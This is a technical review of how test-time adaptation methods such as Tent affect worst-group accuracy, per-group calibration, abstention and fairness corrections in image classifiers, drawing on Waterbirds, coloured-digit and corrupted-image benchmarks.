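When all groups share the same corruption, the directions that reduce each group's error mostly agree. If fog adds 3 to a feature in every image, subtracting the batch mean removes the 3 from all of them, and a step that corrects the remaining error for common images will usually correct it for rare ones. In Zhao and colleagues' randomly ordered test, which used one corruption per run, Tent raised average accuracy further, from 64.3% to 68.5%. According to Zhu and colleagues, a group's effective number of examples can exceed its actual size if learning about another group helps to classify it. A rare group photographed in the same fog as the majority can therefore benefit, because the majority's many images give a better estimate of the fog's effect than the rare group's few.

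## What benchmark tests show about worst-group error

Few studies of test-time adaptation report worst-group accuracy, and most of those use Waterbirds or coloured handwritten digits. On Waterbirds, three studies found that Tent lowered worst-group accuracy by 7 to 11 percentage points while changing average accuracy by less than 2 points. However, in tests that separated Tent's two changes, most of this loss came from the new batch statistics rather than the entropy step.

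### Waterbirds and coloured digits

Three research groups adapted a ResNet-50, a standard image network with batch normalisation, to the Waterbirds test set. Lee and colleagues introduced DeYO in *Entropy Is Not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation*, Nguyen and colleagues introduced DualTTA, and Chen, Du and colleagues (2025) introduced NCTTA in *Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation*. Each cell in the table gives average accuracy and then worst-group accuracy, in per cent.

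| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | Lee and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues | Chen, Du and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 83.2 / 64.9 | 81.8 / 62.9 | 92.1 / 70.9 |
| New batch statistics only | – | – | 91.2 / 61.8 |
| Tent | 83.0 / 54.1 | 83.6 / 55.0 | 91.7 / 63.5 |
| EATA | 82.4 / 52.4 | 80.7 / 52.2 | 91.5 / 63.1 |
| SAR | 82.6 / 53.4 | 82.9 / 53.6 | 91.3 / 62.1 |
| MEMO | 82.3 / 50.5 | – | 92.5 / 64.7 |
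| DeYO | 87.4 / 73.9 | 87.2 / 72.0 | 92.9 / 75.7 |
| DualTTA | – | 88.4 / 72.5 | – |
| NCTTA | – | – | 93.1 / 76.6 |

In Lee and colleagues' test, Tent's average accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points, but its error rate in the worst group rose from 35.1% to 45.9%, almost a third more mistakes.

In Nguyen and colleagues' test, average accuracy rose by 1.8 points while worst-group accuracy fell by 7.9, so an operator who saw only the average would have called the result a success. They describe the average as taken across the four groups. If it weights the groups equally, and the same group was worst both times, the mean accuracy of the other three rose from 88.1% to 93.2%.

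EATA and SAR, which learn only from confident predictions, did slightly worse than Tent for the worst group in all three studies. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that the source model's most confident predictions in this group are its least accurate. They ranked the group's predictions from most to least confident and calculated the error rate for the top share, for every possible size of share. These error rates averaged 56.3%, compared with an error rate of 35.1% for the whole group.

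The losses were larger on the coloured digits whose link between colour and class reverses in the target data. Both studies in the next table used a ResNet-18, a smaller network that also has batch normalisation.

| Coloured digits, ResNet-18 | Lee and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 63.4 / 20.1 | 63.5 / 20.1 |
| Tent | 57.1 / 9.8 | 56.5 / 9.0 |
| EATA | 60.8 / 18.0 | 60.7 / 17.6 |
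| SAR | 58.4 / 12.4 | 58.1 / 11.8 |
| MEMO | 63.8 / 6.2 | – |
| DeYO | 78.2 / 67.4 | 78.0 / 65.6 |
| DualTTA | – | 82.1 / 68.8 |

Tent roughly halved the worst group's accuracy. The source model misclassified four out of five of that group's images, so an update that strengthens its predictions starts from mostly wrong pseudo-labels. MEMO raised average accuracy by 0.4 points but cut worst-group accuracy from 20.1% to 6.2%, a drop that is not visible in the average.

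### Batch statistics or the entropy step

Most worst-group results give only the combined effect of Tent's two changes, new normalisation statistics and entropy minimisation. Chen, Du and colleagues also tested the new statistics alone. The new statistics lowered worst-group accuracy by 9.1 points, from 70.9% to 61.8%, and adding entropy minimisation raised it by 1.7 points. Average accuracy fell by 0.9 points and then rose by 0.5.

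On Waterbirds, the worst group loses its accuracy before any gradient step, so greater confidence is probably not the main cause.

The make-up of the dataset suggests one way this could happen. Water backgrounds appear in 25.9% of the training images but in half of the test images. A feature that equals 1 for a water background and 0 for land would have normalised values of 1.69 and −0.59 with the stored statistics, but 1.00 and −1.00 with new statistics from a typical test batch.

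If the network treats high values as evidence for a waterbird, a land background now counts about 70% more strongly against that label, and a water background counts about 40% less strongly for it. Waterbirds on land become harder to recognise, and landbirds on water become easier. Accuracy would fall for waterbirds on land, which are probably the worst group because they were the rarest in training, while average accuracy would change little. The calculation is only an illustration, because real networks mix many features in each layer.

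Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023) provide more comparisons in *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation*, which benchmarks existing methods and proposes no new one. They ran most methods in two ways, either resetting the model after each batch or carrying its changes over to the next. In both cases they used the true labels to choose how many update steps to take on each batch, and when carrying changes over they also searched for the best learning rate. The results therefore estimate what a method could achieve with ideal tuning, which an operator without labels cannot carry out.

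The table converts their error rates into accuracies. The Waterbirds columns give worst-group accuracy, and the last column gives overall accuracy on coloured digits.

| Accuracy (%) | New batch statistics? | Waterbirds, reset | Waterbirds, carried over | Coloured digits, carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | No | 70.9 | 70.9 | 14.4 |
| New statistics only | Yes | 61.9 | 61.9 | 16.1 |
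| Tent | Yes | 62.3 | 75.8 | 15.7 |
| Conjugate pseudo-labels | Yes | 62.1 | 76.3 | 12.7 |
| SHOT | No | 70.6 | 73.0 | 10.3 |
| MEMO | No | 65.7 | – | – |

When the model was reset after each batch, Tent's entropy step added only 0.4 points to the effect of the new statistics. When changes accumulated, it added 13.9 points and raised worst-group accuracy to 75.8%, above the source model. Conjugate pseudo-labels, which come from Goyal and colleagues' theory linking pseudo-labelling to entropy minimisation, behaved the same way. Both updates can evidently help the worst group on Waterbirds a great deal, provided that someone uses labels to decide when to stop.

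SHOT and MEMO keep the stored statistics, so they come closest to isolating the effect of maximising confidence. SHOT, which combines entropy minimisation with pseudo-labels and a reward for varied predictions, barely changed worst-group accuracy when reset after each batch. MEMO lowered worst-group accuracy by 5.2 points, so maximising confidence can harm the worst group even without new batch statistics. This result may not apply to Tent, though, because MEMO adapts to one image at a time and minimises the entropy of the average prediction over many altered copies of that image.

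T3A had the highest worst-group accuracy in the benchmark, at 77.7%. It leaves the network's weights unchanged and adjusts only the reference point, or prototype, that represents each class.

### When the colour reverses

In the coloured-digit column, by contrast, new statistics slightly improved accuracy and the updates then reduced it. Conjugate pseudo-labels lost 3.4 points relative to the new statistics alone, although the same method gained 14.4 on Waterbirds. SHOT fell 4.1 points below the source model. Tent's loss of 0.4 points is too small to mean much.

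These digits come from a different dataset than the one in the earlier table, although both are called ColoredMNIST. The digit determines the class exactly in Lee and colleagues' version, but in Zhao, Liu and colleagues' version the label is a noisy function of digit and colour, and its correlation with the digit is only 0.75. Relying on colour therefore helps a model more during training. When the colours reverse, the model's accuracy is 14.4%, far worse than guessing on a two-class task.

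The source model's accuracy probably explains much of the difference between the two datasets. On Waterbirds, even the worst group starts with mostly correct pseudo-labels, so accumulated updates can correct some of the rest, whereas on these digits most pseudo-labels are wrong from the start. None of the methods reached the 50% expected from random guessing, even with labels to guide the tuning.

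### Networks without batch normalisation

A network with group or layer normalisation would allow a direct test of the entropy step, but none of the four studies reports worst-group accuracy for one. Zhao, Liu and colleagues tested several such networks on images with the most severe artificial corruptions. The table gives average accuracy for Tent.

| Network and data | Source model | Tent, reset | Tent, carried over |
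|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-26, group normalisation, CIFAR-10-C | 69.1% | 70.0% | 63.2% |
| Small vision transformer, layer normalisation, CIFAR-10-C | 85.8% | 87.4% | 91.9% |
| ResNet-50, group normalisation, ImageNet-C | 29.6% | 30.1% | 23.2% |
| Larger vision transformer, layer normalisation, ImageNet-C | 33.1% | 33.9% | 56.7% |

The entropy step alone raised accuracy by 23.6 points in one network and lowered it by about 6 points in two others. Its effect also varied within the ResNet-26, where accuracy rose from 78.4% to 85.3% under defocus blur but fell from 43.9% to 13.6% under one kind of noise. The entropy step can therefore do harm even without the effect of batch statistics, but the result depends heavily on the network and the data.

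### The same loss on different images

The effect of the entropy step also depends on which predictions it makes more certain. Lee and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds by adding parts of DeYO, such as its shape check, to Tent one at a time. They label the results in their table as averages, but the figures match the worst-group accuracies they report elsewhere in the study.

| Images that the update uses | Worst-group accuracy |
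|---|---|
| All images (Tent) | 55.3% |
| Low-entropy images | 54.9% |
| Images that pass the shape check | 66.6% |
| Images that pass both filters | 62.6% |
| Images that pass the shape check, with extra weight for certainty and shape | 76.0% |
| Images that pass both filters, with the same extra weight (DeYO) | 73.1% |

Every version minimises entropy and uses new batch statistics, but the best is about 21 points above the worst. Adding the entropy filter lowered accuracy in each of these pairs. The comparison may be somewhat uneven, because Lee and colleagues raised DeYO's learning rate fivefold on Waterbirds to make up for the many images it discards.

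Chen, Du and colleagues' results also support the conclusion that a model can become more certain and do better on its worst group when the update learns from suitable images. In their tests, new statistics alone lowered worst-group accuracy below the source model's. DeYO's update raised it by 13.9 points, to 4.8 points above the source model's.

### Hard conditions are not small groups

*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, published in August 2026, tested Tent on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C under 75 conditions, each combining a type of corruption with one of five severity levels. Tent helped most where the source model was weakest, which seems at first to contradict the idea that adaptation harms the groups on which a model already performs badly.

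| Severity | Source model | New statistics only | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mildest) | 86.9% | 90.4% | 90.9% |
| 3 | 74.9% | 86.5% | 87.6% |
| 5 (most severe) | 56.5% | 79.6% | 81.4% |

Tent gained 13.3 points on average across all conditions, and the new statistics alone gained 12.2. Each adaptation method did worse than the source model in six or seven conditions. These were mainly mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus, where the source model was already right at least 90% of the time.

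A type of corruption is not a group in the sense used here. For each condition, the researchers started with a fresh copy of the source model and gave it 10,000 images with the same corruption. The new statistics could therefore fit that corruption exactly, and no other kind of image influenced the update. But in Waterbirds, all four groups arrive in the same batches and share one set of statistics and parameters. Waterbirds on land differ from the majority in how the background relates to the label, not in a shared blur or noise that a new mean could remove.

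The pattern is also weak evidence about the effect of raising the model's confidence. At the highest severity, replacing the batch statistics accounts for 23.1 points of Tent's 24.9-point gain, and the entropy step accounts for 1.9. On noise, replacing the statistics alone brought an average gain of 25.9 points. In Zhao, Liu and colleagues' ResNet-26, which has no batch statistics to replace, the entropy step did the most damage on noise.

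The study's version of EATA discarded so many images that its accuracy differed from that of the new statistics alone by only 0.09 points on average. If EATA is similarly inactive elsewhere, its results show roughly what new statistics do alone. In Lee and colleagues' Waterbirds table, worst-group accuracy was 52.4% with EATA and 54.1% with Tent, which would again mean that the new statistics caused a large loss and the entropy step recovered a little of it. On the coloured digits, EATA reached 18.0% and Tent 9.8%, so the entropy step would account for most of the loss.

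This reading fits the tests that did separate the two changes, but EATA is only a rough stand-in. Nguyen and colleagues found that it still learned from 15.6% of the coloured digits.

### How far to trust the results

The four studies with Waterbirds results are not fully independent. Chen, Du and colleagues used benchmark software released by Zhao, Liu and colleagues, and both studies report almost the same worst-group accuracy for the source model (70.9% in both) and for new batch statistics alone (61.8% and 61.9%). They probably adapted the same trained network. The finding that batch statistics cause most of the loss on Waterbirds may therefore rest on a single source model.

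Lee and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues also report figures within about two points of each other on both datasets, for every method that both studies include. Nguyen and colleagues took their two spurious-correlation tests from Lee and colleagues' study, so they may have reused much of its set-up.

Across studies, the source model's average accuracy on Waterbirds ranges from 81.8% to 92.1%, and its worst-group accuracy from 62.9% to 70.9%. Differences in training explain some of this variation. Lee and colleagues trained for 200 passes through the data, while the benchmark's source models also learned to predict how far an image had been rotated. The averages may also weight the groups differently. Changes within one study are therefore more informative than comparisons between studies. Tent lowered worst-group accuracy by 10.8, 7.9 and 7.4 percentage points in the three studies that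 ran it without using labels to tune it.

Tuning matters at least as much as the choice of method. Zhao, Liu and colleagues found that Tent reached 73.3% accuracy on noisy CIFAR-10 images with one update step per batch, but 33.7% with five steps at the same learning rate. Tent's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 63.5% in Chen, Du and colleagues' tests, which mostly used default settings, and 75.8% with label-based tuning. That 12.3-point gap is as large as the one between Tent and DeYO in their table. The tuned figure is inflated because the tuning used labels from the same images on which accuracy was measured. Even so, a poor result for Tent may partly reflect poor settings.

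Researchers who propose a new method also choose how to run the methods they compare it with. Lee and colleagues adjusted DeYO for each dataset, raising its learning rate on Waterbirds and dropping its entropy filter on the coloured digits. DeYO's advantage still seems real. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds stayed between 71.7% and 74.8% over a wide range of thresholds for the shape check. Two later teams also found that it raised worst-group accuracy, by 9.1 and 4.8 points, although they had an interest in showing that their own methods did better. By contrast, the researchers who found that Tent did badly were proposing competing methods, so that result favoured them.

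Both datasets are artificial. Each has two classes, four groups and one known spurious feature, whose correlation with the class changes abruptly between training and use. Real data usually contain several weaker correlations, some of which persist after deployment. A loss of 7 to 11 points on Waterbirds is therefore good evidence that ordinary adaptation can harm a group without much effect on the average, but a poor estimate of the size of that harm in a hospital or a bank.

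## What adaptation does to calibration, group by group

When a model loses accuracy on a small group, users can still catch many of its mistakes if its confidence in them is lower. Entropy minimisation makes this harder because it raises confidence whether or not accuracy improves. Several studies have measured the overall effect on calibration, but we found none that measured calibration by group before and after such an update, so the evidence about groups is indirect.

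### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches the share of its predictions that are right. Of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. The usual summary measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts N predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin b by its number of predictions n:

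ECE = Σ (n_b/N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here is an invented example with 100 predictions.

| Confidence range | Predictions | Average confidence | Number right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 20 | 60% | 11 | 55% | 5 points |
| 70–90% | 30 | 80% | 21 | 70% | 10 points |
| 90–100% | 50 | 96% | 45 | 90% | 6 points |

The ECE is 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 7 percentage points. Because this model is overconfident in every bin, the ECE equals its average confidence (84%) minus its accuracy (77%). If it were overconfident in some bins and underconfident in others, the ECE would be larger than that difference.

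Calibration within a group applies the same test to that group alone, and a model can be well calibrated overall but not within any group. Suppose a model is 80% confident in every prediction, but is right for 90% of one group and 70% of another of the same size. It is perfectly calibrated overall and 10 points off for each group. *FairCal* (2021) reports a similar problem in face verification, which checks whether two photographs show the same person. After a standard correction, the models were well calibrated overall but not by group. Calibration errors were larger for the Caucasian groups, because the models were more accurate on them than their corrected confidence implied. The group with the worst calibration therefore isn't always the one with the lowest accuracy.

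Calibration is also hard to measure in small groups. If a bin holds ten predictions, each with an 80% chance of being right, its accuracy will differ from 80% by about 10 points on average by chance. A perfectly calibrated model could therefore have an ECE near 10% on a group of 100 people spread over ten bins. *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), a study of skin cancer detection, notes that methods for calibrating many subgroups at once need a lot of data for their guarantees to hold.

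### Why confidence rises without accuracy

Entropy is lowest at 100% confidence, and a model that is always certain is calibrated only if it is always right. Ordinary labelled training has no such pull towards certainty. Suppose a model cannot tell some bird pictures apart, and 80% of them show waterbirds. If it gives each one a probability p of being a waterbird, its average labelled loss is

−0.8 log p − 0.2 log(1 − p)

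which is lowest at p = 0.8. Moving p from 0.8 to 0.95 raises this loss from 0.500 to 0.640, because of the landbirds among the pictures. The same move lowers the entropy from 0.500 to 0.199. The predicted class stays the same, so accuracy is still 80%, and a calibrated model has become overconfident by 15 points.

Two studies from August 2026 found this pattern in models that classify a picture by comparing it with written descriptions of the classes. *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration* (2026) found that entropy minimisation lowered entropy for right and wrong predictions alike. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) tested whether the added certainty causes the miscalibration. For each prediction that adaptation had made more certain, it restored the original entropy by rescaling the class scores, which leaves the predicted class unchanged.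 The ECE was then 5.2% with one adaptation method and 4.9% with another. Correcting only the predictions that had become less certain gave 11.8% and 9.3%, respectively.

### Overconfidence during a run

Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, tracked calibration error while Tent adapted a network to CIFAR-10 images with one type of noise. The error rose steadily as the updates continued and had tripled by the end of the run. Since the type of noise never changed, the updates themselves are the likely cause.

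They also tested temperature scaling, a common calibration fix that divides all of a model's class scores by one number chosen on labelled source data. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the ECE still averaged 21.9% across several adaptation methods and networks. The number was chosen for the source model and source data, and both have changed by the time it is applied. Nam and colleagues propose replacing the model's confidence with a consistency score. Their method alters the style of an image's internal features 20 times and counts how often the prediction stays the same. It lowers the score if the prediction also stays the same when the content is distorted. This reduced the average ECE to 7.7%. However, a lake behind a bird is content rather than style, so a prediction based on the lake could probably pass the check.

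An older comparison suggested that the choice of training signal affects calibration. In *Contrastive Test-Time Adaptation*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2022) adapted models from computer-rendered objects to photographs. SHOT, which minimises entropy, had an ECE of 2.97%, while their own method, AdaContrast, had 0.65%. AdaContrast uses contrastive learning and takes each pseudo-label from the average prediction for similar images. The researchers attribute its lower ECE to avoiding entropy minimisation, but AdaContrast was also more accurate (84.5% against 78.3%), which by itself reduces overconfidence.

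Despite its low overall ECE, SHOT also had a large error in its worst bin, where confidence and accuracy differed by 39.16 points. Given the overall ECE, that bin can have held at most about 7.6% of the images. A small group could be just as badly calibrated while the overall ECE stayed low.

### When adaptation improves calibration

Adaptation can also make an overconfident model better calibrated if its accuracy rises by more than its confidence. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured accuracy and ECE on ImageNet images with the heaviest corruption, using a ResNet-50 with batch normalisation and a vision transformer.

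| | ResNet-50, accuracy | ResNet-50, ECE | Transformer, accuracy | Transformer, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 17.9% | 12.6% | 39.8% | 7.5% |
| New batch statistics only | 33.7% | 2.7% | – | – |
| Tent | 43.1% | 8.5% | 53.9% | 8.8% |
| EATA | 48.4% | 14.3% | 62.6% | 14.6% |
| EATA-C | 49.5% | 5.7% | 66.7% | 5.1% |

Tent lowered the ResNet-50's ECE from 12.6% to 8.5% because accuracy more than doubled. All of that improvement came from the new batch statistics, which cut the ECE to 2.7%. The entropy step then raised it to 8.5%, even while adding 9.4 points of accuracy. The transformer has no batch statistics to replace, and Tent raised its ECE slightly although accuracy rose by 14 points.

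The averages combine very different results, and calibration can get worse even when accuracy improves a lot. On snowy pictures, Tent cut the ResNet-50's ECE from 25.3% to 6.5%. On pictures with altered contrast, it raised accuracy from 5.3% to 30.0%, but the ECE also rose, from 6.7% to 21.9%.

EATA's higher ECE may partly reflect longer adaptation without a reset. Tan and colleagues reset Tent before each type of corruption but let EATA's changes accumulate over all 15. On the first type, when EATA had no changes from earlier types, the ResNet-50's ECE was 10.5% with EATA and 11.7% with Tent.

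### Attempts to limit overconfidence

EATA-C, their revision of EATA, replaces most of the entropy loss. It runs each selected image through the full network and through a version that randomly skips some layers, and trains the reduced version to match the full one. It also lowers the entropy when the two predict the same class and raises it when they disagree. When the researchers tested the parts separately on the transformer, resetting it before each corruption, the matching loss alone gave 65.6% accuracy and an ECE of 3.3%, while the entropy rule alone gave 53.4% and 4.1%. Tent, under the same resets, had about the same accuracy as the entropy rule and twice its calibration error.

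COME, which adds a "don't know" option to the model's output, comes with a theorem that limits confidence. With C classes, let u₀ be the source model's uncertainty about an image, between 0 and 1, and δ the amount by which adaptation may change it. Then Zhang and colleagues prove that

confidence ≤ 1/(1 + (C − 1)·exp(−C/(u₀ − δ)))

The limit is too loose to matter, because with ten classes it never falls below 99.95%, even if the source model was completely uncertain. In practice the protection comes from a rule that stops an update from raising confidence just by making all the class scores larger. Adding this rule to Tent raised accuracy from 52.8% to 60.9%, while adding only the "don't know" option gave 52.7%.

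Like COME, EATA-C offers little protection when the source model is confidently wrong, because the two versions of the network would then probably agree.

### A 35-point gap behind a 9.8-point average

An overall figure can hide large differences between groups. Suppose, as an invented example, that an adapted model decides 1,000 cases, 900 from group A and 100 from group B.

| | Cases | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap | Mistakes implied by confidence | Actual mistakes |
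|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 900 | 90% | 97% | 7 points | 27 | 90 |
| Group B | 100 | 60% | 95% | 35 points | 5 | 40 |
| Overall | 1,000 | 87% | 96.8% | 9.8 points | 32 | 130 |

The overall gap between confidence and accuracy is 9.8 points, but for group B it is 35 points, and the model makes eight times as many mistakes on B as its confidence implies. Confidence barely differs between the groups, so a user who sees only the confidence cannot tell that predictions for B are much less reliable.

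Correcting the overall figure would still leave both groups miscalibrated. If the operator subtracted 9.8 points from every prediction's confidence, average confidence would match overall accuracy, but group A would be underconfident by 2.8 points and group B would still be overconfident by 25.2.

The Waterbirds results suggest that real gaps of this kind can grow during adaptation. In the test by Lee and colleagues, Tent lowered worst-group accuracy by 10.8 points, so overconfidence in that group must have grown unless the model's average confidence there fell by at least as much. New batch statistics can lower confidence, but the entropy step tends to raise it.

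Studies of adaptation with labels come closest to measuring this effect. *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models* (2024) compared LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, with retraining the whole model. Calibration was similar for both, including in the subgroups with the highest ECE, although LoRA showed some signs of overconfidence. Training with labels penalises confident mistakes, so the result is weak evidence about adaptation without them. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) found that better overall performance did not consistently narrow the gaps between groups defined by race, sex or imaging view, but it did not examine calibration.

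### Systems that refer uncertain cases

Many systems decide only the cases they are confident about and refer the rest to a person, a practice called abstention or selective classification. It usually raises average accuracy, but Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found that it can improve accuracy less for the worst-performing group, or even lower that group's accuracy.

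The tests covered five datasets and did not involve test-time adaptation. Average accuracy rose on all five as the models abstained more often. Worst-group accuracy fell on CelebA, where the task was to recognise hair colour, and both rose and fell as abstention increased on Waterbirds, chest X-rays and online comments. On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining on half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst.

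To explain this, Jones and colleagues give each prediction a margin, which is its confidence if it is right and minus its confidence if it is wrong. They measure confidence as half the log-odds of the predicted class, so a confidence of 1 corresponds to a probability of 88%. A system that abstains when its confidence is below a threshold τ is right when the margin is above τ and wrong when it is below −τ. For symmetric margin distributions that meet a mild condition, they prove that abstention raises accuracy if accuracy without abstention is above 50%, and lowers it if that accuracy is below 50%. The table shows this for three groups with Gaussian margins, a standard deviation of 1 and a threshold of 1.

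| Accuracy if the model decides every case | Share it decides with the threshold | Accuracy on those cases |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 62% | 98% |
| 60% | 33% | 68% |
| 40% | 33% | 32% |

Abstention cuts the error rate by about four fifths in the first group and a fifth in the second, but raises it in the third. If adaptation pushes a group's accuracy below 50%, abstention can therefore start to increase that group's error rate. In Lee and colleagues' test on Waterbirds, the worst group's accuracy was close to that threshold, at 54.1%, after adaptation with Tent.

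Higher confidence also means that fewer cases are referred at a fixed threshold. If an update doubles a model's log-odds, a prediction at 80% confidence rises to 94% and passes a 90% threshold. An operator could undo this by raising the threshold, as long as the update keeps the predictions in the same order of confidence. Jones and colleagues prove that changing confidence without changing this order leaves accuracy the same for any given share of cases decided.

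Entropy minimisation can also make confidence worse at ranking right predictions above wrong ones, which changing the threshold cannot fix. Zhang and colleagues found that it left confidence almost the same for right predictions, wrong predictions and images of unknown classes. On corrupted ImageNet pictures, a confidence threshold that catches 95% of the mistakes would also flag 67.5% of the source model's right predictions. Tent raised that figure to 70.1%, even though it made the model more accurate, while COME lowered it to 66.5%.

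Some of the damage to calibration can occur before adaptation. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models for satellite and aerial images on increasingly corrupted data. Abstaining on the least confident 10% of cases helped on clean data, but the benefit disappeared as the corruption grew. For the most overconfident models, abstaining lowered accuracy.

Referral can be unfair in the opposite way too. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) consider a hypothetical lender that withholds its model's predictions when their entropy is high. Applicants from under-represented groups may have thinner credit records and so receive more uncertain predictions. The lender would then send a larger share of these applicants to manual review, where they would wait longer and depend more on the individual loan officer. The researchers argue that this could be unlawful discrimination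 in the United Kingdom. They prefer showing every prediction and marking the uncertain ones, but leave open whether this improves decisions.

Before entropy minimisation, the lender refers too many people from the small group. Afterwards, the model could make confident predictions about them, so the lender would refer fewer and act on more wrong predictions. The fall in that group's referral rate could look like progress on fairness.

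Even a nearly ideal referral system has drawbacks. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested clinicians with a system that hid 28 of 135 predictions, chosen because the model was right on only 10% of them on average. Hiding them reduced the harm from relying on wrong predictions but increased false negatives. The researchers used the correct answers to choose which predictions to hide, which an operator cannot do.

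### Calibration or equal error rates

Recalibrating each group separately can correct the miscalibration, but calibration within groups generally conflicts with equal error rates when an outcome is more common in one group than another.

Take a model that predicts each person's risk of a disease. Let π be the share of a group that has the disease, a the average predicted risk among its sick members, and b the average among its healthy members. If the predictions are calibrated, the average predicted risk in the whole group must equal π:

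π·a + (1 − π)·b = π

Rearranging gives b/(1 − a) = π/(1 − π). Two groups with the same a and b must therefore have the same π, unless prediction is perfect (a = 1 and b = 0). Suppose 20% of one group and 5% of another have the disease, and sick people in both have an average predicted risk of 60%. Healthy people then have an average predicted risk of 10% in the first group and 2.1% in the second. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan published the general result in 2017.

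With one cut-off for everybody, a larger share of the healthy people in the first group would usually score above it, so false-positive rates would also differ. Separate cut-offs can equalise the error rates of the final decisions, but people with the same predicted risk would then receive different decisions. Letting the classifier abstain on some cases allows some compromise. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Schreuder and Chzhen that equalised odds cannot always hold if a classifier must decide every case.

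An operator who recalibrates after adaptation therefore has to check error rates again, and may have to choose which of the two criteria matters more. Recalibration also doesn't correct the model's mistakes. In the earlier example, lowering group B's average confidence from 95% to 60% would close the gap, but the model would still misclassify 40 of the 100 people. With a 90% threshold, the system would refer most of the group to manual review.

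Fitting a separate correction for each group needs labelled target data from that group, and the correction can go out of date as the model keeps adapting. *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition* (2026) warns that a correction learned on one population may not suit another. It also finds that having less data from a subgroup can make the predicted probabilities worse even while the model gets better at ranking cases.

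## What adaptation does to fairness training

Before deploying a model, developers can train it to treat groups alike, or adjust its decisions so that it does. Entropy minimisation does nothing to preserve this fairness. Its loss depends only on the model's predictions, as Wang and colleagues point out, so it contains no term for differences between groups. Whether the model stays fair depends on how the developers made it fair and on what has changed in the data. In the clearest test, on photographs of faces, the dataset shift undid the fairness training before any adaptation. Self-training then raised accuracy but left the gap between groups about as wide.

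### What the update leaves in place

One kind of fairness training adds a penalty to the loss. A common version trains a second network to predict each person's group from the main network's internal features, and trains the main network to make those predictions fail. If the features have the same distribution in every group, so does any score computed from them, and later layers can change without breaking demographic parity. But training achieves this only on the source data. After a shift, group membership may again be predictable from the features, and an update like Tent's also changes the features.

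Fairness that depends on a balance between features is more fragile. Suppose a score is the sum of two features, one averaging 0.5 higher in group A and the other 0.5 higher in group B, so that both groups have the same average score. If adaptation scales the first feature up by 20%, group A's average score becomes 0.1 higher than group B's.

The penalty may also suit one population but not another. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) proves that if training and target data have the same distribution, removing group information from the features either changes nothing or discards useful information. The method therefore assumes that the training data contain a bias that is absent from the target data.

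A second kind of fairness training gives the worst-served group more weight. Suppose the training data has 90 majority images for every 10 minority images, and developers count each minority image nine times so that both groups have equal total weight. Tent doesn't use those weights. If a target batch has the same mix and the model is equally confident on both groups, the minority's share of the gradient drops from 50% to 10%. The earlier training still helps somewhat, because a group with higher starting accuracy gets better pseudo-labels.

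### Thresholds that shrink towards 0.5

Developers can also set a separate decision threshold for each group without changing the model. An update that makes the model more confident weakens this correction, even if the model still ranks everyone in the same order.

Suppose a lender approves applicants in group A if their score is at least 0.6 and applicants in group B if it is at least 0.4, and adaptation then doubles every logit. A score of 0.6 has a logit of 0.405. After doubling, an applicant reaches 0.405 with an original logit of only 0.203, which is an original score of 0.55. The threshold of 0.6 now acts like 0.55 on the old scores, and by the same arithmetic 0.4 acts like 0.45. In general, if adaptation multiplies every logit by k, a threshold t acts like an old threshold t′ with

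log(t′/(1 − t′)) = (1/k) · log(t/(1 − t))

As k grows, every threshold moves towards 0.5. The next table shows the effect on approvals if the original logits are Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and mean 0.405 in group A and −0.405 in group B.

| | Threshold on old scores, A | Threshold on old scores, B | Approved, A | Approved, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adaptation | 0.60 | 0.40 | 50% | 50% |
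| Logits doubled | 0.55 | 0.45 | 58% | 42% |
| Logits quadrupled | 0.53 | 0.47 | 62% | 38% |
| One threshold of 0.5 for everybody | 0.50 | 0.50 | 66% | 34% |

Doubling the logits brings back about half of the gap that the thresholds had removed. But with one threshold of 0.5, doubling them would not change any decisions, because it never changes a logit's sign. A lender could therefore test the update on an uncorrected model, see no effect, and still lose part of the correction in the model it uses.

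If the lender knew that the update had doubled every logit, moving the thresholds to 0.69 and 0.31 would restore the old decisions. Real updates don't scale logits so uniformly. If this one doubled only group A's logits, the lender would approve 58% of group A and still 50% of group B. The lender could use the unlabelled scores to reset its thresholds for demographic parity, but not for equalised odds.

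### Harm from the shift and harm from the update

When a gap between groups appears after deployment, the cause may be the shift, the adaptation or both. Separating them requires measuring the gap in three settings: the source model on source data, the source model on target data, and the adapted model on target data.

Even the effect of the shift can be ambiguous, because the target population often differs from the source population as well. *FairDomain* (Tian, Wen et al., 2024) avoided this by using two kinds of retinal image of the same patients, with 10,000 patients for detecting glaucoma and 10,000 for outlining parts of the optic nerve. Gaps between demographic groups widened markedly when models moved from one kind of image to the other. The change in imaging method must have caused this, since the patients were the same and the models had not yet adapted.

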